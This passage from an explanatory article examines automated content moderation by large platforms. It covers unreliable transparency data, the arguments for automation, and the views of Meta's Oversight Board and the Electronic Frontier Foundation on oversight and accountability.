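Even basic counts were doubtful. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

The database should let outsiders see which decisions are fully automated, but its records of this have also been unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but recorded the same kind of work in the database as not fully automated. Observers who can't tell whether a person took part in a decision can't judge whether human review improved it.

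Before the new reports came out, Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, criticised how platforms were carrying out these duties. It suggested checking platforms' reports against those of other organisations, such as the bodies that settle disputes. If a platform reported an error rate of 1% but lost half of its disputes, regulators would know what to investigate. The contrast would not prove that the 1% was false, because disputed cases are harder than average.

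### The argument for more automation

The case for automation includes more than cost. Software can handle billions of posts, spare reviewers graphic material, and combine clues that look harmless separately. Meta gives the example of a hijacked account, where the AI detected a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. When abuse suddenly increases in one language, a platform can also add computing capacity faster than it can hire reviewers who speak that language.

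Accuracy can also be a reason to automate. As shown earlier, review makes a system worse when reviewers reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. If Meta's models outperform its reviewers on a certain kind of post, even when the models are unsure, a legal duty to send those posts to people would cause more mistakes. But only Meta can currently check whether its models do outperform its reviewers on such posts.

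The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, accepts much of this argument. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the March plan could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI still has trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones, and called for regular audits of the models in use.

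In October the Oversight Board began work on guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites comments on how platforms should route content and when they should escalate it to people. The board has had confidential early access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to judge the routing rules but not free to publish them. It has not yet recommended escalation by uncertainty or by any other rule.

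York and McSherry recall that in 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted automated moderation to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. The foundation no longer expects it to be temporary and now concentrates on controlling it. In a second article from July 2026, York and McSherry argue that accountability must keep pace with automation. They begin with a leaked Meta document about errors by the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. The public learned about those errors from a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, rather than from a transparency report.
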